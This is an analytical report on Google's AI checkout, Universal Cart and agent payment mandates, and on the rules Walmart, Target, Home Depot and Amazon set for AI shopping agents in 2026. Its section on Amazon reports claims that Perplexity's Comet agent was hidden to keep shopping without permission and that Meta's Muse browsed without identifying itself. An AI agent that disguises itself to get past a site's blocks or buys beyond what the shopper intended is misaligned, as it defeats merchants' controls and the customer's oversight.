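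Gap wanted to make it easier to choose a size and pay. It adopted a system from Bold Metrics that recommends a size during a conversation with an AI assistant, in place of a size chart. Native checkout would make paying easier. The two belong together because faster checkout doesn't help a shopper who doesn't know which size of jeans to order, and shoppers return jeans that don't fit.

Gap's technology chief, Sven Gerjets, also gave control as a reason. He told CNBC (2026) that Google's protocol was designed to give merchants more control over the whole shopping experience, while OpenAI's was designed more for finding products. This is compatible with Walmart's recent decision to leave a chatbot's checkout for more control, because Gerjets was comparing two companies' protocols, while Danker was comparing a chatbot's checkout with Walmart's own. Google's protocol also supports Walmart's preferred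 approach through embedded checkout.

Gerjets said nobody knew what the business would look like in five years. Joining early is partly a way for a clothing company to find out. He also said Gap wanted to work with all the AI companies to be wherever its customers were.

As in January, some reports claimed more than the announcement did. The headline of MediaPost's *Gap Becomes First Retailer To Launch AI Checkout In Google Gemini* is wrong to call Gap the first, because Etsy and Wayfair had already been live for almost six weeks. PYMNTS's *Gap Teams With Google for Agentic Clothing Shopping*, which summarised CNBC's report, more carefully called Gap the first major fashion brand to do this. Retail TouchPoints' *Gap Dives into AI Commerce with Checkout on Google Gemini* (2026) said the brands "will soon be shoppable", consistent with Gap's own use of the future tense. None of these sources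 makes clear on what day people could first buy Gap jeans in Gemini.

Few other retailers joined Gap that week in offering checkout inside a chat. Sephora was launching an app in ChatGPT with its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, but left in-app checkout for later. Shopify said that millions of its merchants could now sell through ChatGPT and Gemini, with customers paying on the merchants' own sites. Axios described Gap as an early test of whether people would start to pay inside a chat.

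### What carries over to Google

In March, Google's native checkout had the same one-item limit as Instant Checkout. A shopper who bought a lamp from Wayfair in Gemini and then wanted a matching rug had to go through checkout again, and might get two deliveries. If Danker was right about the five boxes, Google had a problem too, and it later added a cart that could hold several items. On 19 March, Google announced new capabilities for the protocol in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026), but this was one day after WIRED's report, too soon to be a response to it.

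Google had an advantage in payment because many shoppers already had a card and address saved in Google Wallet. OpenAI could charge the card of a paying ChatGPT subscriber, but people who used ChatGPT for free might have to enter their details first. If typing in details put Walmart's customers off, Google's native checkout should do better, but saved cards would make no difference if the parcels put them off.

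The type of retailer matters at least as much. Walmart's regular customers fill a cart over several days, so a separate purchase interrupts that. Someone who buys a ring from an Etsy seller expects it to arrive by itself, and a floor lamp from Wayfair needs its own box anyway. By Danker's explanation, Etsy and Wayfair, Google's first two retailers, risked less by selling one item at a time than Target, whose customers often want shampoo, socks and cereal in the same order. The ChatGPT figure is therefore a better guide to Target's risk than to Etsy's.

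Sparky's performance in Gemini wouldn't settle the question for Google either, because Walmart planned to take the payment itself. A retailer that uses native checkout could run a fairer test on its own. Google lets merchants turn on the "Buy" button for individual products, so Gap could turn it on for a random half of its jeans and leave the other half with an ordinary link to its website. Gap could then count how many of each it sells to people who saw them in Gemini, including those who come back a day later to pay.

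## From a buy button to a shared cart, May to October 2026

For its first three months, native checkout worked only in AI Mode and the Gemini app. On 5 May 2026, the "Buy" button also appeared in ordinary search results. Brodie Clark, who had also noticed the February launch, found it on a listing for a Wayfair sofa, according to PPC Land (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands UCP Checkout To Main Search Results* (2026) describes a test the next day that gave the same result, with the billing and delivery details already filled in.

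A sofa was a slightly surprising choice, because Google excludes products with non-standard delivery fees, such as freight, from native checkout. Wayfair presumably charged an ordinary delivery fee for this one, or none, so at least some large furniture could have a "Buy" button.

Two weeks later, on 19 May, Google announced Universal Cart at I/O, its annual developer conference. The cart would lift the one-item limit and hold products from several retailers while the shopper decided. Google said in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) that the cart was coming to Search and the Gemini app in the United States "this summer", and later to YouTube and Gmail.

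Google launched Universal Cart in the US on 15 October, about three weeks after the end of summer, and announced it that day in *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) says the launch was on a Wednesday, but 15 October was a Thursday, and the article gives the correct date further down. Some people may have had to wait a little longer, since *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (EconoTimes, 2026) said Google had "started" bringing the cart to US users. Google gave no new schedule for YouTube or Gmail.

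### Before the shopper pays

A shopper can add a lamp while chatting with Gemini and a lipstick while using Search, and both go into the same cart. At this point Google only keeps a list. According to Google's *购物车 API 实现*, the Chinese edition of its cart guide for developers, Google does not contact a shop each time somebody adds one of its products. The shop therefore doesn't know that the shopper wants the lamp and can't set aside its last one.

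This takes away a source of sales for retailers. When shoppers abandon a cart on a retailer's own website, the retailer can often email them a reminder or show them ads for what they left behind. PPC Land cites industry figures that nearly 70% of carts are abandoned, and says retailers recover substantial revenue through these reminders and ads. With Universal Cart, Google sends the reminder, and can tell shoppers when a price drops or a sold-out product is back in stock. The cart also shows each product's price history.

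The cart also finds promotional codes, but reports differ on what it does with them. Schwartz (2026), in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search*, wrote that it would add available codes automatically. EconoTimes wrote only that it could show them, so the shopper might still have to enter the code.

Google built the cart on Google Wallet, so it can also suggest which card to use. For example, if one of a shopper's two saved cards pays 5% back at a certain shop, using it for an $80 order would save $4. The shopper could easily miss that saving if the offer arrived in an email months ago. Google can consider only the cards and loyalty schemes it knows about, so the shopper may have a better card than the one it suggests.

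In May, Google also promised that the cart would detect incompatible products. It gave the example of a shopper building a PC with parts from several retailers. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* described a warning that a processor would not fit the chosen motherboard, along with suggested replacements. EconoTimes and Schwartz did not mention this check when covering the October launch, so it may not have been ready. If Gemini wrongly approved a part, the shopper would have to return it to the retailer, which had no control over the advice.

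### Google Pay or the shop's own website

Shoppers can buy what is in the cart through native checkout or cart transfer. In native checkout, they press "Checkout on Google" and pay with Google Pay. Cart transfer moves the products to the retailer's website. A retailer can offer both. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google mock-up of a cart from an imaginary shop, Everloom, with a "Buy now" button above a second button for paying on Everloom's site.

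Cart transfer is technically quite simple:

1. The shopper presses the button to check out on the retailer's site.
2. Google sends the retailer a single request with all the product codes and quantities.
3. The retailer creates a cart in its own system and replies with the total and a link.
4. Google sends the shopper to that link, where the products are waiting.
5. The shopper pays as on any other visit to the site.

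*Cart API*, Google's English overview for developers, describes the transfer as one-way. The transfer fills the shop's cart but does not handle payment. If the shopper then removes the lamp on the shop's site, there is no reason to expect it to disappear from the cart on Google.

Google tells retailers that cart transfer is a chance for "upselling and cross-selling". This answers the objection that native checkout deprives shops of visits to their websites. Cart transfer is somewhat less convenient for shoppers, who may have to sign in or type an address.

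### An order from two retailers

Suppose a shopper's cart holds a $40 lamp from one shop and a $30 T-shirt from another. Each shop has to sell its own product, even though the cart looks like a single purchase. The table shows the result of each route.

| | Google Pay for both | Cart transfer for both |
|---|---|---|
| Where the shopper pays | On Google's screen | On two shops' websites |
| Payments | Two | Two |
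| Orders | Two | Two |
| Deliveries | At least two | At least two |
| Google's "My orders" page | Both orders | Probably neither |

These numbers are inferred from how Google's system works, because Google has not published an example with two retailers. Each native checkout session belongs to one retailer, which charges the card and issues its own order number, so a second retailer needs a second session. The protocol's cart, as Gupta announced it in March, was for several items "from a single store".

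Developers outside Google have run into the same limit. In August, the makers of STAASH, a planned online store selling several independent brands, asked whether one checkout could cover all the brands in a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Multi-merchant cart/checkout in UCP*. They said they had found no documentation or working example, and asked whether to run a separate checkout for each shop and combine the checkouts on their own screen.

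Google could also show one button that completes both purchases. The shopper's card statement would still show two charges, and each shop would send its own confirmation, so Schwartz's description of shoppers being able to "check out in a single" cart is easy to misread. In May, Search Engine Land made the narrower claim that Google would let people check out with their "preferred retailer".

Separate orders can also cost more. If both shops charge $6 for delivery on orders under $50, a shopper whose $70 cart is split into two orders below that limit pays $12 for delivery. A single shop with the same rule would deliver the whole $70 order free.

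The PC is more difficult because each retailer checks its own stock during checkout and can refuse the order if a part has sold out. Somebody who buys from three retailers could receive a processor and a case but no motherboard, and would then have to find another motherboard or return the rest.

In March, Walmart's Daniel Danker said that shoppers in ChatGPT feared getting five boxes. Universal Cart fixes that problem only for products from the same retailer, so a shopper can now buy running shoes and a T-shirt from one shop in one order, with one delivery charge. Shoppers who buy from several retailers should still expect a separate box from each.

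### Which route Walmart and Wayfair use

Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and some Shopify merchants as retailers that support checkout from the cart. In May, its examples of Shopify merchants were the beauty brand Fenty and the shoe company Steve Madden. Neither list includes Etsy or Gap, but their products may still work in the cart because Google gave only examples.

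Wayfair has used native checkout since February, and may accept transferred carts too.

It is uncertain whether Walmart will use native checkout or cart transfer. Google listed it in February for native checkout, but a month later Danker called that way of selling temporary. Cart transfer would let Walmart suggest extra products and show advertising again, though it would take customers out of Gemini, where Walmart had planned to keep them. Cart transfer is still the better guess for the October launch, but neither company has confirmed it.

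Constantin wrote in her opening sentence that the cart "takes the payment through Google Pay". She listed Walmart among the participating merchants but did not establish that its customers now pay this way.

The two routes also cover different products by default. Google tells developers that a retailer has to turn on native checkout for each product, while cart transfer includes every product approved for Google's free listings unless the retailer excludes that product.

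This makes the cart more useful to shops with unusual goods. Native checkout excludes engraved rings, for example, but if a jeweller accepts transferred carts, a shopper can put one in Universal Cart and add the name on the jeweller's website.

### PayPal, Affirm and Klarna

Google said in January that PayPal would "soon" become another payment option. *OpenAI's ACP and Google's UCP*, an article published that month by the payment company Checkout.com, also described PayPal as planned. There was still no sign of it by late November, and nobody seems to have announced its launch.

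Google's instructions suggest that it had not quietly added PayPal as a payment option. In July, Google told merchants that checkout used card numbers stored in Google Wallet and that more forms of payment "may become available in the future". In late November, its guide for shoppers still listed the "Pay with GPay" button as the only way to pay. PayPal does take part through Braintree, but that does not let shoppers pay from a PayPal balance. After a cart transfer, shoppers can use any payment method the retailer's own website accepts, which may include PayPal.

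On 20 May, Google said it would soon add "buy now, pay later" options from the lenders Affirm and Klarna to Google Pay. The shopper repays the lender in instalments. For example, someone buying a $400 rug might pay $100 now and the rest in three further payments. The cost depends on the lender's terms.

By June, Google had added instructions for a "Pay over time" option to its help page for agentic checkout, the feature that buys products on retailers' websites. Google said the option was available for select purchases in Gemini and AI Mode. Shoppers choose it at checkout, then pick a plan on the merchant's site and accept the terms. Google said that it does not provide the loan and that merchants set minimum and maximum amounts.

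So some shoppers could probably pay in instalments by the summer. But the page does not name the lenders, and choosing a plan on the merchant's site differs slightly from the option inside Google Pay that Google promised in May. It is therefore unclear whether Affirm or Klarna worked for native checkout purchases by then.

### Google Pay in Walmart's stores

On 21 August, Google announced that customers would be able to pay with Google Pay by tapping their phones at some US Walmart and Sam's Club locations from the following week (Parikh, 2026, *Tap to pay with Google Pay is coming to Walmart*). The companies planned to reach all US stores by the end of 2026 and fuel stations by the middle of 2027.

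The August announcement changes very little in Gemini, because Walmart can accept Google Pay in its stores without accepting it online. But it removes one reason to think Walmart wanted to avoid Google Pay altogether, and it gives Walmart's regular customers a reason to save a card in Google Wallet.

Google Pay may also appear at the end of a cart transfer. Simons (2026) reported in *Google Pay direct checkout is making it easier to buy from websites* that Google launched a feature in June that shows a shopper's Google Wallet cards on a retailer's own checkout page. If a retailer has adopted it, shoppers who leave Google to complete an order can still pay with a card saved in Google Wallet. The retailer would keep control of the checkout page, which might suit Walmart well. Simons did not say which retailers had signed up.

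### Letting an agent spend money

Native checkout and cart transfer both require a person to approve each purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol is Google's plan for purchases made when nobody is there to approve them. Google introduced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard, according to Constantin.

The shopper sets the limits in advance. For example, they might tell an AI agent to buy a particular model of running shoe in size 9 for no more than $90. The agent does nothing while the price is $95, but if it falls to $85 overnight, the agent can buy the shoes while the shopper sleeps.

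The shop needs to know that the agent has permission, so the protocol records the shopper's instructions in a "mandate", a digital document that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. If an agent changed the $90 limit to $900, the mandate would no longer be valid. The shopper, the shop and the payment processor share this record and can refer to it if there is a dispute.

PPC Land reported that the version of the protocol that allows purchases when the buyer is absent dates from 28 April 2026. At about the same time, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. Mastercard contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent, which checks whether a transaction matches what the customer authorised.

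A mandate protects well against overspending, but it can't guarantee a sensible purchase. If the shopper asks for "black running shoes under $90", thousands of products may qualify, and the agent could pick a pair that wears out in a month. The mandate would show that the agent had followed its instructions, though the shopper could still return the shoes if the shop allowed it.

Shoppers do not seem able to use any of this yet. In May, Google said it would bring the protocol to its products "in the coming months", starting with Gemini Spark. In September, its answers to developers' questions still described the protocol as useful for "future scenarios" involving autonomous agents. Google does not appear to have announced a launch since, and anyone buying in the Gemini app in late November had to press "Pay with GPay" themselves.

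The nearest thing available is agentic checkout, which waits for a price to fall but buys only after the shopper confirms. If the price rises after that, the order fails and the shopper pays nothing.

### The merchant hub

In September, Google was testing a new area of Merchant Center where retailers could set all this up. It was visible only to pilot merchants in the United States, according to Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*. *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* (Southern, 2026) reported on 16 September that Google was adding tests for cart transfer and checkout. In early October, nine days before the cart's launch, trade publications reported that the area was reaching more US merchants.

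In the hub, a retailer selects which features it wants to support. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* describes three:

| Option | What the shopper can do | What the retailer has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Cart transfer | Fill a cart on Google and pay on the retailer's site | One connection that creates the cart |
| Native checkout | Pay on Google's screen | Three connections to open, change and complete an order, plus delivery updates |
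| Account linking | Use loyalty benefits and member prices | A secure way to sign in to the store account |

Cart transfer is by far the easiest way for a retailer to join. A retailer that offers only this does not have to give Google product warnings or customer support details, because shoppers will see them on the retailer's own site. To offer native checkout, a retailer also has to accept an additional contract with Google. Once a retailer has passed the tests, Google's support team reviews the integration before it goes live.

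Google says in its answers to developers that native checkout does not affect how it ranks offers. OpenAI, by contrast, had taken Instant Checkout into account in its rankings. Offers with native checkout on Google do get a button for buying directly, which could attract more shoppers to a listing in the same position.

The hub also has a page of statistics on how shoppers move through checkout. A retailer could use it to see, for example, whether people give up when they learn the delivery cost, which would otherwise be hard to tell when the checkout page belongs to Google.

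Rijo explained that merchants still had to wait for Google to select them, even with the hub. Google did not disclose how many merchants it had selected or how it chose them.

### Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom

Australia came first among the three countries in Google's May expansion plan. In June, Google presented the checkout in Sydney with five retailers: Adore Beauty, the hardware chain Bunnings, Kogan, Petbarn and the fashion shop The Iconic. As in the United States, reports disagreed about whether it had started. The fashion trade magazine Ragtrader wrote that Google had launched the protocol in Australia, allowing people to buy within Search, AI Mode and the Gemini app. ChannelNews reported in *Google Taps Aussie Retailers For AI Shopping Checkout Push* that the checkout "will soon launch".

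The second version is more likely to be right. Michael Schneider, the managing director of Bunnings, said in June that its products would be available in AI Mode "in the next two weeks", according to iTnews' *Bunnings to sell through Google AI Mode*. If Bunnings kept to that plan, its customers could buy this way by about the end of the month. They could buy only one item at a time, the same limit Americans had in February. This is awkward for a hardware shop, because customers usually need items that go together, such as a roller and paint.

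There is less evidence about Canada. By July, Google's help page for merchants covered products for sale in the United States, Canada and Australia, but Google told readers there only that they "may see this checkout experience soon". Google's developer guide also has an example of how to display Quebec's sales tax next to the federal one. These preparations do not show that anybody in Canada had bought anything this way.

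The merchant hub, the tool retailers use to join, is on a later schedule. In June, Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* said the hub would reach the United States, Canada and Australia "in the coming months". By October, Google had moved Canada and Australia to early 2027. This does not necessarily delay checkout itself, and Bunnings and the other Australian retailers had arranged to take part without the hub. Smaller shops in both countries will probably have to wait for it.

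Google has not given a date for the UK. In late November, the UK was also not on the list of countries where the Gemini app offers any shopping features, so British users would first need the product listings and comparisons that Americans got a year earlier.

### The European Union

Google's expansion plan in May did not include the EU, and Google did not add it in October. No EU country is on the Gemini app's list of countries for shopping either.

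Constantin connects this to a ruling under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra obligations on the largest online platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million, including €460 million for favouring its own services over competitors' in search results, including those for shopping and hotels. The Commission gave Google 60 days to stop. After that, it could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the average daily worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

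Constantin writes that Europe's absence "is not an oversight". That is an inference, since Google has not publicly given the fine as its reason. Google left the EU out of its plan in May, two months before the fine, which weakens that explanation. But Google already knew about the investigation, and its lawyers could well have advised against adding a new shopping service to European search results while the Commission was deciding the case.

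The article's subheading goes further and says that the Commission fined Google for "exactly that kind of placement". "Exactly" overstates the similarity. The fine concerned how Google treated its own services in search results. Universal Cart is also a Google service inside Search, and a price comparison website might complain that Google gives the cart a position no competitor can have. But the products in the cart belong to retailers such as Nike and Walmart, and the Commission has not ruled on whether such a cart breaks the law.

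Payment and tax rules may also be a factor. European law usually requires an extra identity check for online card payments, and prices there normally include tax, so Google would have to adapt its checkout. But the UK has similar rules, and Google still plans to launch there. The Digital Markets Act does not apply in the UK, which makes it a plausible part of the explanation.

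## Retailers' rules for AI shoppers and the use made of checkout by late 2026

On 21 October 2026, six days after Google launched Universal Cart, Walmart published its first general rules for AI agents that shop for its customers. It announced Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own place in a customer's account, and the Agent Gateway, a direct connection to Walmart's systems. It also set terms that agents must follow or be shut out.

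Several AI companies had just released agents that can buy things. Meta launched Muse in September, and people have downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. OpenAI launched its Dots agents the same month. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, which can make online purchases with the user's approval.

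### How an Agent Profile works

Until now, an agent shopping at Walmart has signed in as the customer and clicked through the website. Walmart complained that the order history doesn't show which purchases the agent made, and that agents can get stuck on pages designed for people (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*).

With a profile, a purchase should go like this:

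1. The customer asks an agent to buy something from Walmart. The first time the agent uses the Gateway, Walmart creates a profile for it.
2. The customer signs in to Walmart and links the profile to their account. The agent gets its own login and doesn't borrow the customer's.
3. The customer approves each purchase, which is the default, or sets a spending limit within which the agent can buy alone.
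4. Walmart lists the agent's purchases separately. The customer can withdraw the agent's access or delete its profile at any time.

Walmart compared this to adding a cardholder to a credit card. It gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples of limits, but Rijo noticed that it did not say whether a limit applies to each order, each day or each month. With a $100 limit per order, an agent could spend $270 on three $90 orders in a week, but a $100 monthly limit would stop the second order. Walmart may also ask the customer to confirm a purchase within the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

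The Gateway lets an AI agent request a product directly from Walmart's computers instead of finding the right button on a web page. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services, according to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026).

In October the Gateway was a trial for invited companies and developers. Walmart creates a profile when an agent first uses the Gateway, so customers whose agent wasn't invited presumably can't get a profile. Otherwise, anyone with a Walmart account can use the tools. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters report published by KSL, confirmed that customers don't need a Walmart+ membership.

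Walmart said Agent Profiles would arrive "in the next month", as James (2026) also reported in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*. That meant by about 21 November, just before Thanksgiving. No launch date has been confirmed, so it is unclear whether Walmart met this deadline. KSL and The Straits Times used "launches" in their headlines for tools that were mostly still to come, much as reporters had done with native checkout in January. EconoTimes more accurately used "prepares".

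### What an agent may do

Under Walmart's terms, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", Sunil reported. An agent may use only the information it needs for the task. It can't see the customer's card details or change the payment method.

Walmart can easily enforce the rules about cards because it holds the card details and can keep them from the agent. The rule about intentions will be much harder to check. If someone tells an agent to buy snacks for a party and it orders 12 bags of crisps, Walmart sees the order but probably not the conversation, so it can't tell whether the customer wanted two bags or 20. The approval step and the right to return the crisps protect the customer better than the rule does.

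Google's planned Agent Payments Protocol would deal with this by recording the customer's instructions in a digital mandate that the shop can check. Walmart's simpler spending limit caps the cost of a mistake but doesn't record what the customer asked for.

Walmart also promised to keep most of a customer's shopping history from the agent. If someone usually buys sourdough bread, Walmart will help the agent find that loaf without revealing the person's other purchases. This protection will probably weaken with use, because an agent that orders someone's usual bread, milk and nappies every week soon accumulates a good deal of information about the household, even if Walmart never shares the shopping history.

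Walmart said that AI agents would see the same prices as people, with offers and fees shown before the purchase. "We price products, not people," it added, according to EconoTimes. This goes further than Google's rule, which only stops retailers from charging more on Google than on their own sites. But Walmart promised to show "applicable" offers, and one customer may qualify for an offer that another does not.

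### Gemini and the October rules

Reports conflict on whether these rules cover Gemini. KSL named Gemini, ChatGPT and Muse among the assistants that the Gateway would let connect directly to Walmart. But the passage Rijo quoted from Walmart's post lists Gemini among the places where Walmart already sells, as one of its "conversational commerce integrations".

Walmart's own wording is the better evidence, and it fits what Daniel Danker had told investors. In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, Danker describes Gemini as a partner for Walmart's own agent, Sparky. Under that arrangement, customers would talk to Sparky inside Gemini and pay Walmart. They would have little use for a profile that separates the agent's purchases from their own, because they would be buying the items themselves.

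The two accounts could both be right if Google later moves its connection to the Gateway. That looks technically possible, because *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) lists the Model Context Protocol as one of four ways to send messages under the Universal Commerce Protocol.

The October rules would matter much more if a Google agent placed orders at Walmart on its own. Walmart was not among the first merchants for agentic checkout, but if Google extended that feature to Walmart's site, it would be the kind of outside software that the terms describe.

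So the rules probably don't apply to a purchase through Sparky in Gemini, but they probably would apply to a Google agent that shopped at Walmart on its own. Neither company has said so directly. It is also still unclear how much of a linked customer's purchase history Google can see under the January agreement. The sourdough promise settles this for agents that come through the Gateway, but perhaps only for those.

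### Target's terms

Target changed its terms to make customers responsible for reviewing what a shopping agent does in their account. It also does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". The link to Gemini is clearer here, because a Target spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that the new wording referred to the coming Gemini assistant, as Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reported.

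Futurism was a little harsh in treating the wording as proof that Target doesn't stand behind its product. According to TechSpot, the spokesperson also said that customers could return anything bought through Gemini under the normal returns policy. The terms matter more when a return can't solve the problem, for example if the customer has already eaten the food or missed the return deadline.

In practice, Walmart treats mistakes in much the same way, letting customers use its returns process if an agent does not act as intended. As far as these reports show, neither retailer has promised to pursue the AI company for the cost, so an error-prone agent could leave the retailer to pay for a lot of return postage.

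### Home Depot

Home Depot endorsed Google's protocol in January but did not announce that it would sell in Gemini. In October its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said it would admit AI shopping agents on condition that they identify themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

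Walmart gets the same two facts, which agent is shopping and for whom, from an Agent Profile that ties a named agent to a particular account. The Universal Commerce Protocol supplies the agent's identity automatically. In native checkout, the retailer learns who the buyer is only when they press "Pay with GPay", unless they have linked a store account. Home Depot would have to decide whether that is early enough.

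Knowing who the customer is helps retailers apply the right prices and delivery terms, as well as deal with fraud. A builder with a trade account may be entitled to different terms from someone buying one paint roller, but an AI agent can't get those terms for the builder if it shops anonymously.

### Amazon on both sides

Amazon has been much stricter. In August 2025 it blocked the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to collect text from web pages. It also changed its policies to forbid agents from imitating human visitors or getting around bot-detection tests, EMARKETER reported.

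In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity, accusing it of hiding an agent in its Comet browser so that the agent could keep shopping on Amazon without permission. A federal judge temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's site in March 2026. In September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, saying that Meta had not obtained permission and had refused a request to leave Amazon out of the service, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI while promoting its own tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

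Yet Amazon joined the technical council that oversees the Universal Commerce Protocol on 24 April 2026, between the court order and the block on Muse. Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the same day, and the council then had ten of a possible 16 members. Rijo called Amazon's arrival "the surprise". Rijo's list of the ten does not include Walmart, which helped to develop the protocol.

Amazon's position is less contradictory than it looks, because Amazon both runs a shop and makes an AI assistant, Alexa+. The assistant needs other companies' shops to accept its orders, and Amazon already gives developers instructions for connecting to Alexa+ through the protocol. A seat on the council gives Amazon a say in how that works without obliging it to sell its own stock through Gemini.

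Amazon's two complaints about Muse also mostly don't apply to the protocol. A shop that uses the protocol has chosen to accept orders from assistants, and every assistant identifies itself. Amazon could therefore sincerely support the protocol and still object to agents that order through its website instead.

The stronger reason for keeping agents out is probably advertising. EMARKETER put Amazon's advertising business at more than 10% of its net revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and saw the restrictions as a way to protect it. Brands pay to be seen by people browsing the site, but an agent sent for one tube of toothpaste buys it without browsing.

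Walmart sells advertising too, so it needs another way to protect this income. Manic (2026) points to one in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, reporting that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. In the mock-shop experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a product's place in a plain ranked list affected what the AI models bought. Walmart could therefore influence an agent's choice by ordering the list, and could in principle sell the top places. Manic gives no evidence that it does.

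Amazon also has more to lose by opening up to AI agents, because it is the largest online retailer in the US and people already go there without an assistant's help. EMARKETER thought that keeping agents out gave Walmart and others a chance to win sales from people who rely on them. The size of that opportunity depends on how many people buy through agents, which is much harder to establish than the retailers' rules.

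### The count of 26 sites

According to the caption of the main picture in Rijo's September 2026 explainer, "just 26 sites have adopted" the protocol. That number is surprisingly low, but the caption gives no source, date or method, so it is not much use.

Because shops publish their profiles at a standard address, a researcher could make such a count by requesting the file from each shop on a list and counting the replies. The result depends heavily on the list. A count of 26 presumably left out most of the millions of merchants that Shopify had connected to chatbots, perhaps because it covered only large retailers or only companies that had built their own connection.

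Even a careful count of profiles would not measure the use of Google's checkout:

- A shop can publish a profile without Google's approval, and then it has no "Buy" button in Gemini.
- A shop may use the protocol only for another assistant, such as Alexa+, or only for cart transfer.
- Etsy counts as one site, although a great many sellers trade on it.
- A profile contains no sales figures, so a shop with no orders counts the same as one with a million.

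Google also extended the protocol to hotels and food delivery in May, so later counts of "sites" might include businesses that aren't retailers.

Survey responses suggest that many merchants are not ready for AI shoppers. Only 15% of merchants surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of the trade publication PYMNTS, said they had product data that agents could read. In another PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made by agents. Google and Walmart have not disclosed what either pays the other.

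### Three ways to count a sale

Reports on AI shopping tend to mix up visits from AI assistants, sales that AI "influenced", and purchases completed inside the assistant. A shopper who asks Gemini about suitcases can be counted in any of the three.

| What the shopper does after asking Gemini | Visit from an AI assistant | Sale "influenced" by AI | Purchase completed on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
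| Clicks a link to a shop, looks around and leaves | Yes | No | No |
| Clicks a link and buys on the shop's website | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fills a cart on Google and pays after a cart transfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the answer and buys in a store the next day | No | Perhaps | No |
| Presses "Buy" and pays with Google Pay | No | Yes | Yes |

Visits to a retailer's site can fall as purchases on Google rise. If 100 people who used to click through to a luggage shop start paying with native checkout instead, the shop's site loses 100 visits and Google gains up to 100 purchases. A holiday report of soaring traffic from chatbots therefore doesn't show that people are using native checkout. It may even mean that they prefer to pay on the shop's own site.

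"Influenced" is the loosest of the three categories because the company making the estimate decides what counts as influence. Salesforce's estimate for the 2025 holidays falls into this category, as would any update for Thanksgiving or Cyber Monday 2026. The poor conversion rate that Walmart reported from ChatGPT falls under purchases on the assistant's screen, but the assistant was OpenAI's, not Google's.

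Walmart's design for Gemini is hard to place in the table. If a customer stays in the Gemini window but pays in Walmart's checkout, one company might count that as a visit and another as a purchase in a chatbot. Anyone comparing Walmart's future figures with Etsy's would first need to know how such sales were counted.

### Walmart's third quarter

Instant checkout purchases are hard to identify from outside the companies. *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported on 19 November that Walmart's online sales in the three months to 31 October grew 23% from a year earlier in the US and 17% worldwide, but it gave no separate figure for sales through Gemini or any other assistant.

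Google deserves little credit for the 23%. Walmart was also pushing faster delivery, paid memberships and its own app. Its stores filled more than 80% of its US online orders, which is how it delivers so quickly. Universal Cart was available for only the last 17 of the quarter's 92 days.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the total could hide. Walmart's sales for the quarter were $188.8 billion. A thousandth of that is $188.8 million, and if the average order is worth $50 (an invented figure), it comes to

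188,800,000 ÷ 50 = 3,776,000 orders,

or about 41,000 a day. So Google could have brought Walmart 41,000 orders every day, which most shops would consider a triumph, and they would have made up 0.1% of its sales. The overall results can't tell us whether the real number was 41,000, 400 or none.

Walmart's executives have said more about their own assistant, Sparky. *AI is ‘reshaping’ Walmart and Sparky is leading the charge* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that David Guggina, the head of Walmart US, credited AI, including Sparky, with marked gains in average order value and conversion. Those gains mostly concern people already shopping with Walmart. They may explain why Walmart wants Sparky inside other companies' chatbots, but they don't show that anyone has bought much through Google.

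It would be useful to know how many native checkout orders were completed, by retailer and month, and how many shoppers saw a "Buy" button. Google has the second number and shares the first with each retailer. Etsy and Wayfair would be the best places to start because they have the longest record, having had native checkout since February.

### Would people let an assistant pay?

Surveys are a poor substitute for sales data, and their results depend heavily on the question. EMARKETER reported that in August 2025 the polling company YouGov found 42% of US adults were likely to let an AI agent buy something for them if it guaranteed the best price. In the ChannelEngine survey of 4,500 shoppers that Axios cited in January, only 17% felt comfortable letting AI complete a purchase.

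Chance can't explain a gap of 25 percentage points, since it would usually move a result of 17% by only about one point either way in a random sample of 4,500 people. YouGov's question guaranteed the best price, which probably explains much more of the gap. Almost everyone likes the best price, but no assistant can guarantee it, especially one that has access only to the products a shop has chosen to send. ChannelEngine asked about trust without offering anything in return, and it may also have surveyed a different mix of shoppers.

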